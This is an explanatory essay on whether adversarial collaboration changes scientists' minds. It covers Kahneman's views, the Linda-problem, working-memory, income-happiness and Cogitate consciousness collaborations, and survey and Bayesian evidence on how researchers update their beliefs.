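# Does Adversarial Collaboration Change Minds? Evidence, Limits and Critiques

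## Kahneman's view: collaboration is useful but rarely changes minds

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a test together, agree beforehand what each possible result would mean, and publish the outcome jointly. The method is an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. It is most familiar in psychology, although economists, consciousness researchers and forecasters have also tried it. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who shared the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics and died in 2024, named the method. He recommended it to his colleagues for more than two decades, but he believed that it rarely changes participants' minds.

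The protocol most closely associated with Kahneman comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They presented the method as new, but four months later they apologised in an *Erratum* to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had published a similar collaboration on goal-setting in 1988.

### The protocol and the dispute behind it

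In their protocol, Mellers and colleagues advise researchers tempted to write a critique of someone else's paper to consider proposing joint work instead. If the theoretical differences are deep, the adversaries (the researchers who disagree) should find an arbiter, a neutral colleague whom both trust to settle disputes, keep records and collect the data. The adversaries then agree on a first study. Each looks for results that would change their mind "at least to some extent" and states in advance how they would interpret an unfavorable result. The arbiter records these statements so that nobody can later argue about what the predictions were.

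Both sides also accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive. Each may then propose one more experiment, so that an adversary disappointed by the result can test an explanation they thought of only after seeing it. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one adversary if the other stops cooperating. If the adversaries still disagree at the end, they write separate discussions in a single article, at a length agreed beforehand.

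These rules came out of a dispute over the "Linda problem". Participants read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This breaks a rule of probability, because two things cannot be true together more often than one of them is true. Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky attributed the error to resemblance, because Linda is more like a typical feminist bank teller than a typical bank teller. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist in Germany, suspected that the wording was to blame in a version that asked how many women like Linda are "bank tellers and active feminists". Some people might read "and" as they would in "friends and colleagues", which adds two groups together. He predicted that the error would disappear with a clearer phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the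 feminist movement", while Kahneman predicted that it would remain.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, ran three experiments in which separate groups estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a given description. In the first, each person also judged an unrelated "filler" category, high school teachers. The average estimate was 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's phrase, as Kahneman had expected, but a parallel story about a man called James produced no error with any wording. Hertwig then asked for a second experiment without fillers, and the two estimates for Linda were 21.4 and 21.8, as he had expected. Kahneman, who called this "a complete surprise", asked for a third with five fillers and a ranking task. The error returned, with estimates of 14.3 for bank tellers and 22.8 for Hertwig's phrase.

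No one had foreseen that the wording would matter only when the fillers were absent. Hertwig acknowledged that ambiguity was only one factor in the error, and Kahneman acknowledged that people override judgment by resemblance under some conditions. Neither abandoned his theory. The three wrote that they had not agreed at the start, "nor do they agree now", but they considered the exercise a success.

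### What counts as changing one's mind

Whether Hertwig and Kahneman changed their minds depends on what the phrase means. Neither changed sides. Belief updating, a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, can happen without changing sides, but nobody recorded either man's probabilities, so we can't tell whether it happened. Both narrowed their claims and conceded something in public. Public concessions don't reliably show how much someone's private beliefs changed, since people may concede with little change or refuse despite a good deal of it. The wider field may also change its beliefs even if the adversaries do not.

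Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, makes clear why changing sides is a poor measure of responsiveness to evidence. In its odds form the rule reads:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if the view is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the rival view is true)*

Suppose someone is 90% sure of a theory, which is odds of 9 to 1, and then sees a result that is three times as likely under the rival theory. Their odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%, so they should still favour the original theory. A second independent result of the same strength would bring them to even odds, and a third would lead them to favour the rival. If they were asked only which theory they favoured, their answer would be the same before and after the first result, even though they had adjusted their confidence correctly.

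The whole shift depends on that factor of three. If the adversary decides, after seeing the result, that their own theory predicted it just as well, the factor becomes one and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean in effect fixes the factor before anyone has a motive to revise it. Kahneman's main worry was that people cannot keep to such an agreement.

### Why Kahneman expected so little

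In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman traced his doubts to experiments he had run about forty years earlier with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They had found an effect in the perception of apparent motion but disagreed about the role of attention in it, and Kahneman proposed that they find out who was right before an upcoming conference. He repeatedly designed experiments that he believed Treisman could not explain, and she agreed beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. Each time they ran one, the result came out as he had predicted, and within minutes she found a plausible reason why it was compatible with her view. When she eventually designed a test of his theory and the result went her way, he did the same. Kahneman called this the "15 IQ point benefit" because people seem to become cleverer when they have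 an unwelcome result to explain. The couple gave their talks without settling the question and took eight more years to publish the work.

Kahneman thought that adversaries who went back on their commitments did so in good faith. Before an experiment, people reason forward from their theory to its consequences. In a good critical test, the theory does not lead to the result without some extra assumption. That assumption is hard to find in advance, so the theorist provisionally agrees that the result would count against them. Once the result is known, it is much easier to work backward from it to a slightly modified theory, and the theorist sincerely concludes that their only mistake was failing to notice that the test proved nothing. Kahneman expected this of adversaries generally and forecast it for the consciousness theorists then taking part in large collaborations.

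*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites, for a different purpose, a finding that fits this explanation. People can think of more criticisms of a plan when they are told it is certain to fail. If the same holds for theories, an arbiter could recover some of the 15 points in advance by asking each adversary to imagine that the unwelcome result has already come in and to explain it.

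Kahneman's second ground was belief perseverance, the survival of a belief after the evidence that produced it has been discredited. *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975) reported the classic experiments, with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, a task that supposedly measured social sensitivity and empathy, according to Anderson, Lepper and Ross. The experimenters gave them false scores and later explained that the scores were random. Participants given high scores still thought better of their abilities than participants given low scores did. Kahneman generalized from such work, arguing that people think they hold beliefs because of reasons but actually accept the reasons because they already hold the beliefs. In politics and religion, he argued, the beliefs come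 from the people they love and trust.

Kahneman's lecture left out a second result from the 1975 experiments. Ross and colleagues reported that when experimenters also explained the perseverance process itself, this generally removed the false self-perceptions. Greenspan and Loftus (2022) pointed out that research on how well such debriefing works is still limited, and a student's opinion of her skill at judging suicide notes is very different from a professor's theory. Still, the result is evidence against treating perseverance as a fixed limit on what people can revise.

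Kahneman's third piece of evidence was his own experience. A chapter of his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* was largely about behavioural priming, the idea that slight cues alter what people do. In the best-known study, by John Bargh, people walked more slowly after being led to think about old age. Kahneman told readers that they had to accept such findings, but many of the studies then failed to replicate. *Reconstruction of a Train Wreck* (Schimmack, Heene and Kesavan, 2017) criticised the statistics behind the chapter, and Kahneman replied in the comments under the post that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". In a passage reproduced in Mind Hacks' *The Social Priming Studies in “Thinking Fast and Slow”* (2017), he wrote that the effects could not be as large or as robust as he had suggested. Five years later he noticed that his view of how the mind works had not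 changed at all, and he could not name one important opinion that he had given up along with the studies. "The evidence is gone, but the beliefs are still standing", he said. He thought the same was roughly true of everyone: "people simply don't change their minds about anything that matters".

### What his own collaborations produced

By his own account, Kahneman's adversarial collaborations ended in draws. In the first formal one, the dispute was over his claim that people feel more regret about things they did than about things they failed to do. Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that, looking back over a lifetime, people dwell more on what they did not do. Kahneman replied that such regrets are wistful and not very painful. In their joint studies, reported in *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998), some regrets over inaction were wistful, while others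 involved real misery. The three described this as "considerable common ground", and Kahneman summed it up in the lecture by saying that everyone had been wrong.

The work with Hertwig was harder. Both men wanted to win, neither entirely trusted the other, and Kahneman recalled it as long and sometimes unpleasant. They finished with considerable respect for each other and stayed on cordial terms.

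Kahneman next worked with a group of British economists. Their working paper, *Is there loss aversion in buying?*, traces the dispute to two earlier experiments, one by each camp, that had reached slightly different conclusions about how people value gains and losses. The joint experiment tested whether buyers experience the money they hand over as a loss or as a gain they have passed up. *Testing competing models of loss aversion* (Bateman, Kahneman and colleagues, 2005) reported results "broadly consistent" with a loss. In the working-paper abstract, they had added that the results did not decisively resolve the question.

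Looking back on these three experimental projects, Kahneman described the results as messy and incoherent, with wrong predictions on both sides every time. (He published another joint paper with an opponent, on income and happiness, in 2023, after the lecture.)

The collaboration Kahneman valued most, with Gary Klein, involved no experiment. Klein studies how firefighters, nurses and other practitioners make decisions, and he admires expert intuition, whereas Kahneman had built his career on studying its failures. They spent about six years working out when an expert's intuition deserves trust, and concluded that the environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues and that the expert must have had long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Accounts of how far they converged differ. In 2009 they reported "agreeing most of the time", with differences that were more emotional than intellectual.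 In 2022 Kahneman said that they "did not really agree", because each had kept his basic beliefs and tastes. In his 2024 memoir, *Conversations With Kahneman*, Klein recalled that they gave up trying to persuade each other early on and "disagreed all the time". He also confirmed that they had agreed on the criteria and become friends.

### The case for collaborating anyway

Although adversarial collaboration seldom changes minds, Kahneman thought it better on nearly every count than having opponents argue in print, which he called "angry science". In those exchanges, critics typically caricature their target's position and attack its weakest argument, almost nobody concedes anything, and the dispute can go on for decades. All of Kahneman's collaborations left the adversaries on friendlier terms than before.

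That benefit may depend partly on who agrees to take part. Gilovich and Medvec were already Kahneman's friends, and another pair of critics at first turned him down, one of them saying that a controversy would be more interesting. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, an exchange with Cory Clark and Lee Jussim, the psychologist Chris Ferguson, who has done a few such projects, said that they seem to work best among people who already like each other. Jussim rejected Kahneman's view that open controversy is wasted effort. He argued that some published errors are matters of definition or logic that no experiment can settle, and that somebody has to point them out.

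Kahneman argued that researchers who test their own theories pick, without quite realising it, designs that are likely to favour those theories. An adversary pushes for designs whose results would be embarrassing. The messy outcomes had disappointed him at first, but on this view a good procedure ought to produce them, because each side learned where its theory failed. He suggested that when neither side will concede, it may be best for both to be wrong.

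Kahneman then borrowed a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to describe what can happen to a theory after an unexpected finding. It undergoes "progressive refinement" if it accounts for the finding and goes on to make new predictions that succeed, and "defensive degeneration" if its proponents only make excuses for it. Everyone can eventually see which is happening, he said, "except perhaps the theorist", so a collaboration can advance a science even if its participants don't change their minds.

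The Linda experiments suggest that an onlooker might tell a respectable after-the-fact explanation from a mere excuse by whether it comes with a new test. Kahneman had to explain why the error vanished without fillers, and he proposed that people think more analytically about an item when they see it alone. He admitted that he had thought of this only after the fact, but he also used it to predict that the error should return if participants are mildly distracted and shrink if they read the items aloud.

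### How far the evidence reaches

Kahneman's case rests mostly on his memory of a handful of episodes, some of them decades old. He was an interested party in them, and nobody measured beliefs before and after. His recollections were also gloomier than the papers he had signed, as the regret and intuition projects show. The papers aren't necessarily more accurate, since both sides must approve the wording of a joint paper and may exaggerate their agreement. But the two accounts differ too much for either to substitute for measuring beliefs.

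The claim about "anything that matters" is hard to test as well. In an interview with Joseph Walker, *Daniel Kahneman — Dyads, And Other Mysteries*, Kahneman said that his collaborators used to complain about how often he changed his mind. He said those changes concerned small things, and that the views he would never give up were "tastes more than beliefs", such as a liking for holistic theories that he had had since he was 18. If he changes his mind only about small things and the views he keeps are tastes, the claim has no counterexamples, but it also has little bearing on the factual disputes that an adversarial collaboration can address.

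Kahneman lowered his estimate of priming effects, narrowed his claim and said so publicly, which are three of the five kinds of change. His general picture of the mind did not change. He thought this was belief perseverance, and it might be, but it might equally be the right response if that picture rested on many other findings. It is impossible to tell which without a record of how much weight he gave the priming studies beforehand.

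Priming was also his main example of a field that moved on while its leading figures conceded nothing. He called the research "effectively dead" because every graduate student now knew better than to stake a career on it. This is good evidence that a field can change without persuading its leading theorists, but adversarial collaboration had no part in the change, so it is weak evidence for the method. The change came from failed replications. FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a catalogue of disputed findings, lists the slow-walking effect as "reversed" and compares Bargh's two experiments, with 30 people each, with later studies of 120 and 66. Kahneman had urged the priming researchers to replicate one another's results cooperatively, but essentially none of them took up the proposal.

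Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the 2001 Linda study without either adversary on the team in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). They found the error again for Linda but not for James, although the third experiment of 2001 had produced it there. FORRT's entry on the study records that they also found no support for Hertwig's explanation from ambiguous wording. The collaboration had left them a test that both sides had once accepted as fair, and their ordinary replication, twenty years later, took the question further than Hertwig and Kahneman had together.

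## The opposing view: participants shift by degrees

The main advocates of adversarial collaboration accept much of Kahneman's account of how scientists behave, but they judge the method by a more modest standard. The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock co-founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helps researchers in dispute run studies together, at the University of Pennsylvania, where Barbara Mellers, the arbiter of the Linda experiments, also works. In slides advocating the method, Clark (2022) cites evidence for "Planck's principle", the idea that a science advances when the defenders of its old theories die. She also notes that scientists' prior beliefs and political leanings affect how they judge research, but she argues that scientists can do better.

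She and her colleagues see the better outcome as a limited revision that both sides can sign. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) argue in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* that many theories in social science hold under some conditions and fail under others. Researchers with opposite findings have often tested different conditions or used one word for two things. At best, a joint study of such a dispute shows when each side is right, and both should then narrow their claims. An arbiter of several collaborations told them that nobody had entirely changed their mind, "but the results so far have not warranted that". On this view, Kahneman was expecting complete changes of mind that the evidence did not justify.

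Bayes' rule gives the argument some support. In the earlier example, a result that favoured the rival theory by three to one lowered someone's confidence in their own theory from 90% to 75%. An adversary who started with 10% confidence in that theory should drop to about 4%. Both move in the same direction, and the gap between them narrows only from 80 points to 71. Two people can both move towards the middle only if the question allows intermediate answers. For example, if one expects an effect in nearly all conditions and the other in almost none, and it appears in half of them, each should move towards the other.

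The advocates also share Kahneman's view that involving opponents makes tests tougher. In *severity and adversarial collaborations*, Mayo quotes Stephen Ceci, Clark and others, who argue that tougher tests should give readers more confidence in the conclusions.

### What participants reported

To find out what adversaries think of the experience, Isch and colleagues searched for published collaborations in spring 2022 and contacted all 87 people involved in 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, most by questionnaire and the rest in interviews. Three of the 29 had been arbiters.

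One question began "Did either of you shift your priors", meaning the beliefs held before the study. Isch and colleagues classified about 34% of the answers as reporting updating, 24% as reporting no updating, and about 41% as saying it was complicated, which works out to 10, 7 and 12 people. Because the question asked about "either of you", a yes might refer to the respondent, the adversary or both, so the 34% can't be read as the share who changed their own minds.

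One respondent said that an analytical decision by their own team had partly caused the clash with the existing model. Others in the "complicated" group said that each theory had evolved a bit, or objected that this was "the wrong question to ask" because scientists' priors have no bearing on science. A respondent who answered no said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider."

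No respondent said that the results had favoured the opponent. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved equally or that the adversary had moved towards them, and five complained that the adversary had moved too little. Isch and colleagues suggest that the losers may not have answered, that these projects may seldom produce clear losers, or that motivated reasoning persists even in a controlled collaboration. The five complaints are weaker evidence of stubbornness than they seem, because a change of the right size can look too small to the other side. In the example above, the adversary at 4% would probably think that the correct fall from 90% to 75% was too small.

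Most respondents found the work harder than their other projects, mainly because of long negotiations over definitions and methods. When asked about interpersonal conflict, they most often reported none, and most of the rest reported minor conflict. A majority rated the result better than their other work, and nobody rated it worse. Twenty-seven said they would do it again, nine of them only in particular circumstances. Without being asked, many also said they had become more sceptical of behavioural science after seeing how easily a design can favour the designer's argument.

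All of this evidence relies on recollection. Nobody recorded the respondents' beliefs at the start, so those who now hold moderate views may have held them all along, and those who moved a long way may have forgotten their earlier views. Recording probabilities before and after, as forecasters debating AI risk have done, would solve that problem but would not supply a comparison group. Researchers also revise their opinions by reading, going to conferences and answering critics in print, and the survey cannot separate those influences from the effect of the collaboration. The quality ratings have a similar weakness, since authors were rating their own papers.

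### Three theories of working memory

Readers can check what participants say about the papers against the papers themselves. *How do scientific views change?* (Cowan, Belletier and colleagues, 2020) describes several years of joint research by three camps with different theories of working memory, the small amount of information that a person can keep in mind and use. Robert Logie's multicomponent theory divides the work among specialised systems, which should be able to operate side by side. In Pierre Barrouillet and Valérie Camos's time-based resource-sharing theory, memories decay unless people rehearse them or refresh them with attention. In Nelson Cowan's embedded-processes theory, the focus of attention holds about three items.

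The camps agreed on a task that should distinguish between these views. Participants saw or heard a list of letters, spent ten seconds judging simple sums, and then recalled the letters. The experimenters first adjusted the difficulty so that each person got about 80% right on each task alone. They then looked for a "dual-task cost", a drop in performance when people did both. *Dual-Task Costs in Working Memory* (Doherty, Belletier and colleagues, 2018) reported four such experiments. A later study extended the work to people aged 18 to 81 and offered them points for prioritizing one task or the other. For most experiments, the camps preregistered their predictions, recording them publicly before seeing the data. Two laboratories ran each study in parallel.

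| Question | Multicomponent | Resource sharing | Embedded processes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does holding letters in mind hurt the arithmetic? | No | Yes | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Does the arithmetic hurt recall of the letters? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the cost of combining tasks grow with age? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Are younger adults better at prioritising one task? | No | No | Yes | No |

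Each theory was right about two of these four outcomes. The camps agreed that no current theory was adequate, and each modified its theory slightly, which brought their predictions closer together. The resource-sharing and embedded-processes camps also had to work out what their theories implied about ageing. But the camps still disagreed on the core question of whether memory and processing draw on a common resource. Cowan and colleagues wrote that the differences "remain rather entrenched", and they still hoped their views would "at least begin to shift toward one another".

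They acknowledged that the paper might overstate the agreement. They needed a consensus to write a joint discussion, and the one they reached was that no theory was adequate, but they suspected that any one camp, given the same data, would have leaned towards its own theory. They also admitted to a flaw in the predictions. The camps had to predict every outcome under time pressure, and afterwards it was sometimes unclear which predictions followed from a theory and which were guesses to fill a gap. That makes it hard to say how much a failed prediction should have weakened a camp's belief in its theory.

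Later writing by proponents of the multicomponent model suggests that their position has softened somewhat, at least on the nature of the dispute. In *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory*, Logie (2023) argued that some of the debates may be "more apparent than real". He pointed out that people use different strategies for the same task, and that averaging across them can mislead theorists. *The multicomponent model of working memory fifty years on*, a 2024 review by proponents of the model, praises the collaboration for making researchers study each other's theories in depth. It also describes most rival accounts as sharing the model's core features and differing largely in "matters of detail and emphasis". This could reflect convergence, or proponents could be claiming common ground without conceding anything.

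### Income and happiness

Kahneman himself provided the clearest case of a public revision. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey that asked Americans yes-or-no questions about their feelings the day before. They concluded that emotional well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income produces the same gain, but stops rising at around $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth disagreed in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He used phone prompts to ask 33,391 employed adults to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale, and found that average happiness rose just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

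Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together, with Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), the three began by accepting that both patterns were real and asked how they could exist in the same data. They hypothesized that happiness levels off only for an unhappy minority. They tested this with quantile regression, which estimates how income relates to different points in the distribution of happiness instead of only to the average. At the 15th percentile, near the unhappy end, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. At the 85th percentile happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below, which they had not expected.

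Both sides had made a mistake. Kahneman and Deaton had treated the Gallup questions as a measure of happiness when they really measured unhappiness. People with high incomes gave on average 89% of the possible positive answers, so the questions could identify unhappy people but could not distinguish contented people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had looked only at averages, which hid the levelling off among the least happy people and the acceleration among the happiest. All these differences are small. Median happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

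This counts against the strongest version of Kahneman's pessimism. He put his name to a paper which states that he had overstated one of his best-known findings, and which accepts his opponent's conclusion about average happiness. The explanation was also more than an excuse. It implied that the plateau should appear in Killingsworth's data among a small unhappy group and at about the same income, after adjusting for inflation, and it did. (Deaton took no part, and a note in the paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses it.)

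Kahneman's revision is weaker evidence against the claim that people don't change their minds about "anything that matters". The plateau still held for some people, so he could narrow its scope without giving it up, and his general view of the mind didn't depend on it. He would probably have counted the revision among the small things on which he often changed his mind. Advocates of adversarial collaboration, though, see corrections of that size as the purpose of the method.

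### How far psychologists move without an adversary

Neither the survey nor these two cases show whether people changed their views as much as they should have. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) did measure this, though the study was not an adversarial collaboration. Participants read summaries of three published social-psychology findings that other teams were about to try to replicate. They estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, which McDiarmid defined as a difference between groups of more than 0.1 standard deviations. Between a year and eighteen months later, they read the replication results and gave new estimates, without a reminder of the old ones. The analysis covered 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students upwards.

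McDiarmid compared their answers with a Bayesian model. It turned each person's first estimates into a bell curve of plausible effect sizes, then averaged that curve with the replication result, giving more weight to whichever was more precise:

*new estimate = (first estimate × its precision + replication estimate × its precision) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)*

Suppose someone's best guess is 0.25 and they are 85% sure that the effect is more than trivial (above 0.1). A large replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting the guess and the new result by their precision (one divided by the variance) gives a new estimate of about 0.07, and confidence that the effect is more than trivial should fall to 27%.

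When confidence should have fallen under the model, psychologists' average confidence fell from 63% to 28%, compared with the model's figure of 5%. When it should have risen, the average rose from 68% to 80%, compared with 97% in the model. Psychologists therefore made roughly three-fifths of the warranted reduction and two-fifths of the warranted increase. The model assumes that people trust the replication, so some of the shortfall could have been reasonable doubt. But the gap remained among participants who gave the replication the highest ratings for quality and similarity to the original. Their average was 17% when the model's figure was 4%, and 83% when it was 98%.

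McDiarmid asked a randomly chosen group to predict how they would respond to various possible replication results. If people find excuses once they see an unwelcome result, as in Kahneman's 15-point effect, they should move less than they predicted. The group moved slightly more, in both directions. McDiarmid also found no good evidence that they became harsher about a replication's methods after its result went against them.

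Personal investment in a finding made little difference. More invested participants lowered their confidence more than less invested ones did. Among participants who started equally confident, each step up a five-point investment scale went with final confidence only about two points higher. In *Can scientists change their minds?*, a commentary on the journal version of the study, Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021) concluded that investment did not undermine updating.

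But these psychologists had not designed the replications or negotiated with an opponent over what the results would mean. They judged three findings from a pool of 35, and few are likely to have built a career on any of them, whereas Kahneman was describing theorists defending their own work. The study is most useful as a benchmark. To show that adversarial collaboration makes people more responsive to evidence, researchers would have to find that adversaries move more than those fractions of the distance, or at least as much when their own theory is at stake.

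### Selection, cost and incentives

Selection bias is the biggest weakness in the advocates' evidence. Everyone who answered Isch and colleagues had finished a collaboration or nearly finished one. They identified one project whose members had given up and published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Researchers who suspect that their theory would fail a fair test also have good reason never to start one, so the theories that most need testing may not get it. Isch and colleagues propose recruiting less central proponents, such as collaborators of the theory's main defender. That would get more theories tested, but a colleague's concession doesn't bind the main defender, who can say that the colleague agreed to the wrong test. It would also make changing minds look easier than it is, because less committed people have less to give up.

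A more ordinary objection is that adversarial collaboration is expensive and laborious. The working-memory project needed a research grant, in-person meetings and postdoctoral researchers whose main job was to run its experiments. Isch and colleagues reply that effort at the design stage saves time in peer review, since the most likely critics are already authors. This is plausible, but they did not measure review times. They also concede that the method suits only some disputes and may slow research down. AI may reduce the labour. Mellers and colleagues have tried an AI-assisted collaboration on minority salience, the degree to which members of a minority stand out to observers, but showing that AI saves time would require comparing such projects with similar ones run without it.

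The two sides may also have unequal reasons to concede. One respondent found the start of the project nerve-racking because the person who proposed it was "10 times more accomplished than me". A junior researcher might concede a point of design, or report agreement, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. A senior researcher may be reluctant to concede because the work of students and co-authors assumes that the theory is right. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) blames entrenched positions on a system that rewards novelty and "supports fiefdoms". Journals make this worse by preferring striking results, because collaborations usually find that both sides were partly right.

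Registered reports are a good remedy for the pressure from journals to produce a clear winner, because editors and reviewers assess the methods and commit to publishing before anyone collects data. Isch and colleagues recommend the format, and Cowan and colleagues want editors to offer the same kind of commitment. The format does little about differences in status or loyalty to allies, but it could make reported agreement more believable.

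In the 1990s, after Michel Treisman criticised a paper by Cowan and two co-authors, the editor of *Psychological Science* offered to publish a new study if the two sides did it together. They ran the experiments but could not agree on what the results meant. The editor suggested separate discussions, but Cowan thought there was too little space, and they settled on a joint text. "The reward of a prestigious publication made compromise easier", Cowan and colleagues recalled. The 1997 article would therefore have given readers the impression that the two sides agreed.

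## Consciousness research: what failed predictions did to proponents and onlookers

Kahneman forecast that consciousness theorists would explain away unwelcome results, and the first of their large collaborations, which tested two theories, has since published its findings. According to integrated information theory (IIT), developed by Giulio Tononi, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as an irreducible whole, a property Tononi measures with a quantity called phi. Its proponents expect phi to be highest in a "hot zone" of mainly sensory areas at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), developed mainly by Stanislas Dehaene, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. The broadcast starts with a sudden burst of activity called ignition and depends heavily on the prefrontal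 cortex, at the front of the brain.

Earlier experiments had done little to decide between such theories. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* reports that Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 of these experiments and could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support. In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation brought rival theorists together, and it later funded five adversarial collaborations. Yaron's supervisor, Liad Mudrik, led the first, Cogitate, with Lucia Melloni and Michael Pitts. Kahneman advised the three leaders and warned them to expect the 15-point effect.

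### The Cogitate test

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested 256 participants. Of the participants, 120 had fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone watched for particular targets in a stream of faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures were easy to see, so a theorist could not blame a failed prediction on weak perception.

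Both camps approved in advance the predictions, the criteria for passing and failing, and what each outcome would mean. Researchers who were committed to neither theory then collected the data in at least two laboratories per method and analysed them without the theorists.

| Question | IIT's forecast | GNWT's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back; adding prefrontal data should not help | In the prefrontal cortex too | Category in both places; orientation at the back but mostly not in the prefrontal cortex; adding prefrontal data did not help |
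| How long does the activity last? | At the back, as long as the picture is visible | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears | Some lasting activity at the back; a prefrontal burst only when the picture appeared |
| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Neither on the agreed measure; an exploratory measure favoured GNWT |

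For the first question, the researchers trained software to guess the picture from the brain recordings. It told faces from objects more than 95% of the time using electrodes at the back of the brain and about 70% of the time using prefrontal electrodes; guessing would give 50%. It could also use activity at the back to tell which way a face was turned, but it could not do this with prefrontal electrode or fMRI data. With prefrontal MEG data it was right 35% of the time, against 33% for guessing, and even that signal may have leaked from the back of the brain.

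GNWT failed most clearly on timing. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the expected pair of bursts. The same analysis found that pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. IIT passed the timing test, but only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture lasted, and information about the orientation of faces faded after half a second.

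IIT failed most clearly on synchrony. Its proponents hold that connections between brain areas help determine what a person experiences, but Ferrante and colleagues found no sustained synchrony at the back of the brain. GNWT's success on the exploratory measure is weaker evidence than success on the agreed measure would have been, because the camps had not based their predictions on the exploratory one.

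### Reasonable defence or moved goalposts?

The project leaders presented the results in New York in June 2023. Melanie Boly, a supporter of IIT, said on stage that they corroborated the theory's overall claim that areas at the back of the cortex are sufficient for consciousness. She attributed the missing synchrony to "sampling limitations". Dehaene joked, "I've decided to follow the advice of Dan Kahneman", and said he was happy because the frontal cortex had responded even to pictures irrelevant to the task. He later told Quanta Magazine that the second burst was probably missing because participants' minds had wandered. Each camp wrote its own discussion in the 2025 paper. The IIT camp acknowledged that the results did not support its synchrony prediction but repeated Boly's overall verdict almost word for word.

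The data do not support so strong a verdict. Electrodes did record a prefrontal response when pictures appeared, and recording without disrupting brain activity cannot show whether the experience would still occur without that response.

Kahneman's warning fits this behaviour well, but some explanations after the fact are correct, and a theorist who offers one is not necessarily changing what counts as a fair test or a failure. Boly's explanation had some basis in the recordings. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas where IIT's proponents expected synchrony, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues accepted that this might explain the result, but they did not find the synchrony with MEG either, which does not depend on where surgeons place electrodes.

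The IIT camp has also put its prediction at risk again. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), including Tononi, describe a similar study in macaques and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They will record from individual neurons and disrupt prefrontal activity to see whether information at the back of the brain survives. IIT still passes only if sensory areas synchronize. If much denser recordings don't find that synchrony, sparse sampling would be a weak explanation for its absence. The camp's other suggestion, that the synchrony may occur at lower frequencies, is less convincing, because the low-frequency synchrony in Cogitate lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was mostly a direct response to the picture's appearance.

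Dehaene's explanation is plausible too. A separate experiment with a surprise memory test confirmed that people had seen the pictures, but they could have seen a picture without noticing the moment it vanished. However, prefrontal information about a picture's category did not return when the picture disappeared, even if participants were searching for that category and so had more reason to pay attention. The explanation would be easy to test by asking people to report when each picture disappears.

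GNWT's later history looks more like moving the goalposts. In the predictions for Cogitate, the absence of prefrontal bursts when a stimulus appeared and disappeared counted against the theory. Gibbons and colleagues now write that a burst at disappearance "is not a direct prediction of GNWT", because it should occur only if the participant is aware of the disappearance. Their criteria list it as a "weak theoretical commitment", and GNWT can pass the timing test without it. The prediction for the interval between bursts has also changed. In Cogitate, activity was supposed to return to baseline while the brain kept the information in a silent form. In the animal protocol, the workspace actively maintains the information for as long as the individual is conscious of it.

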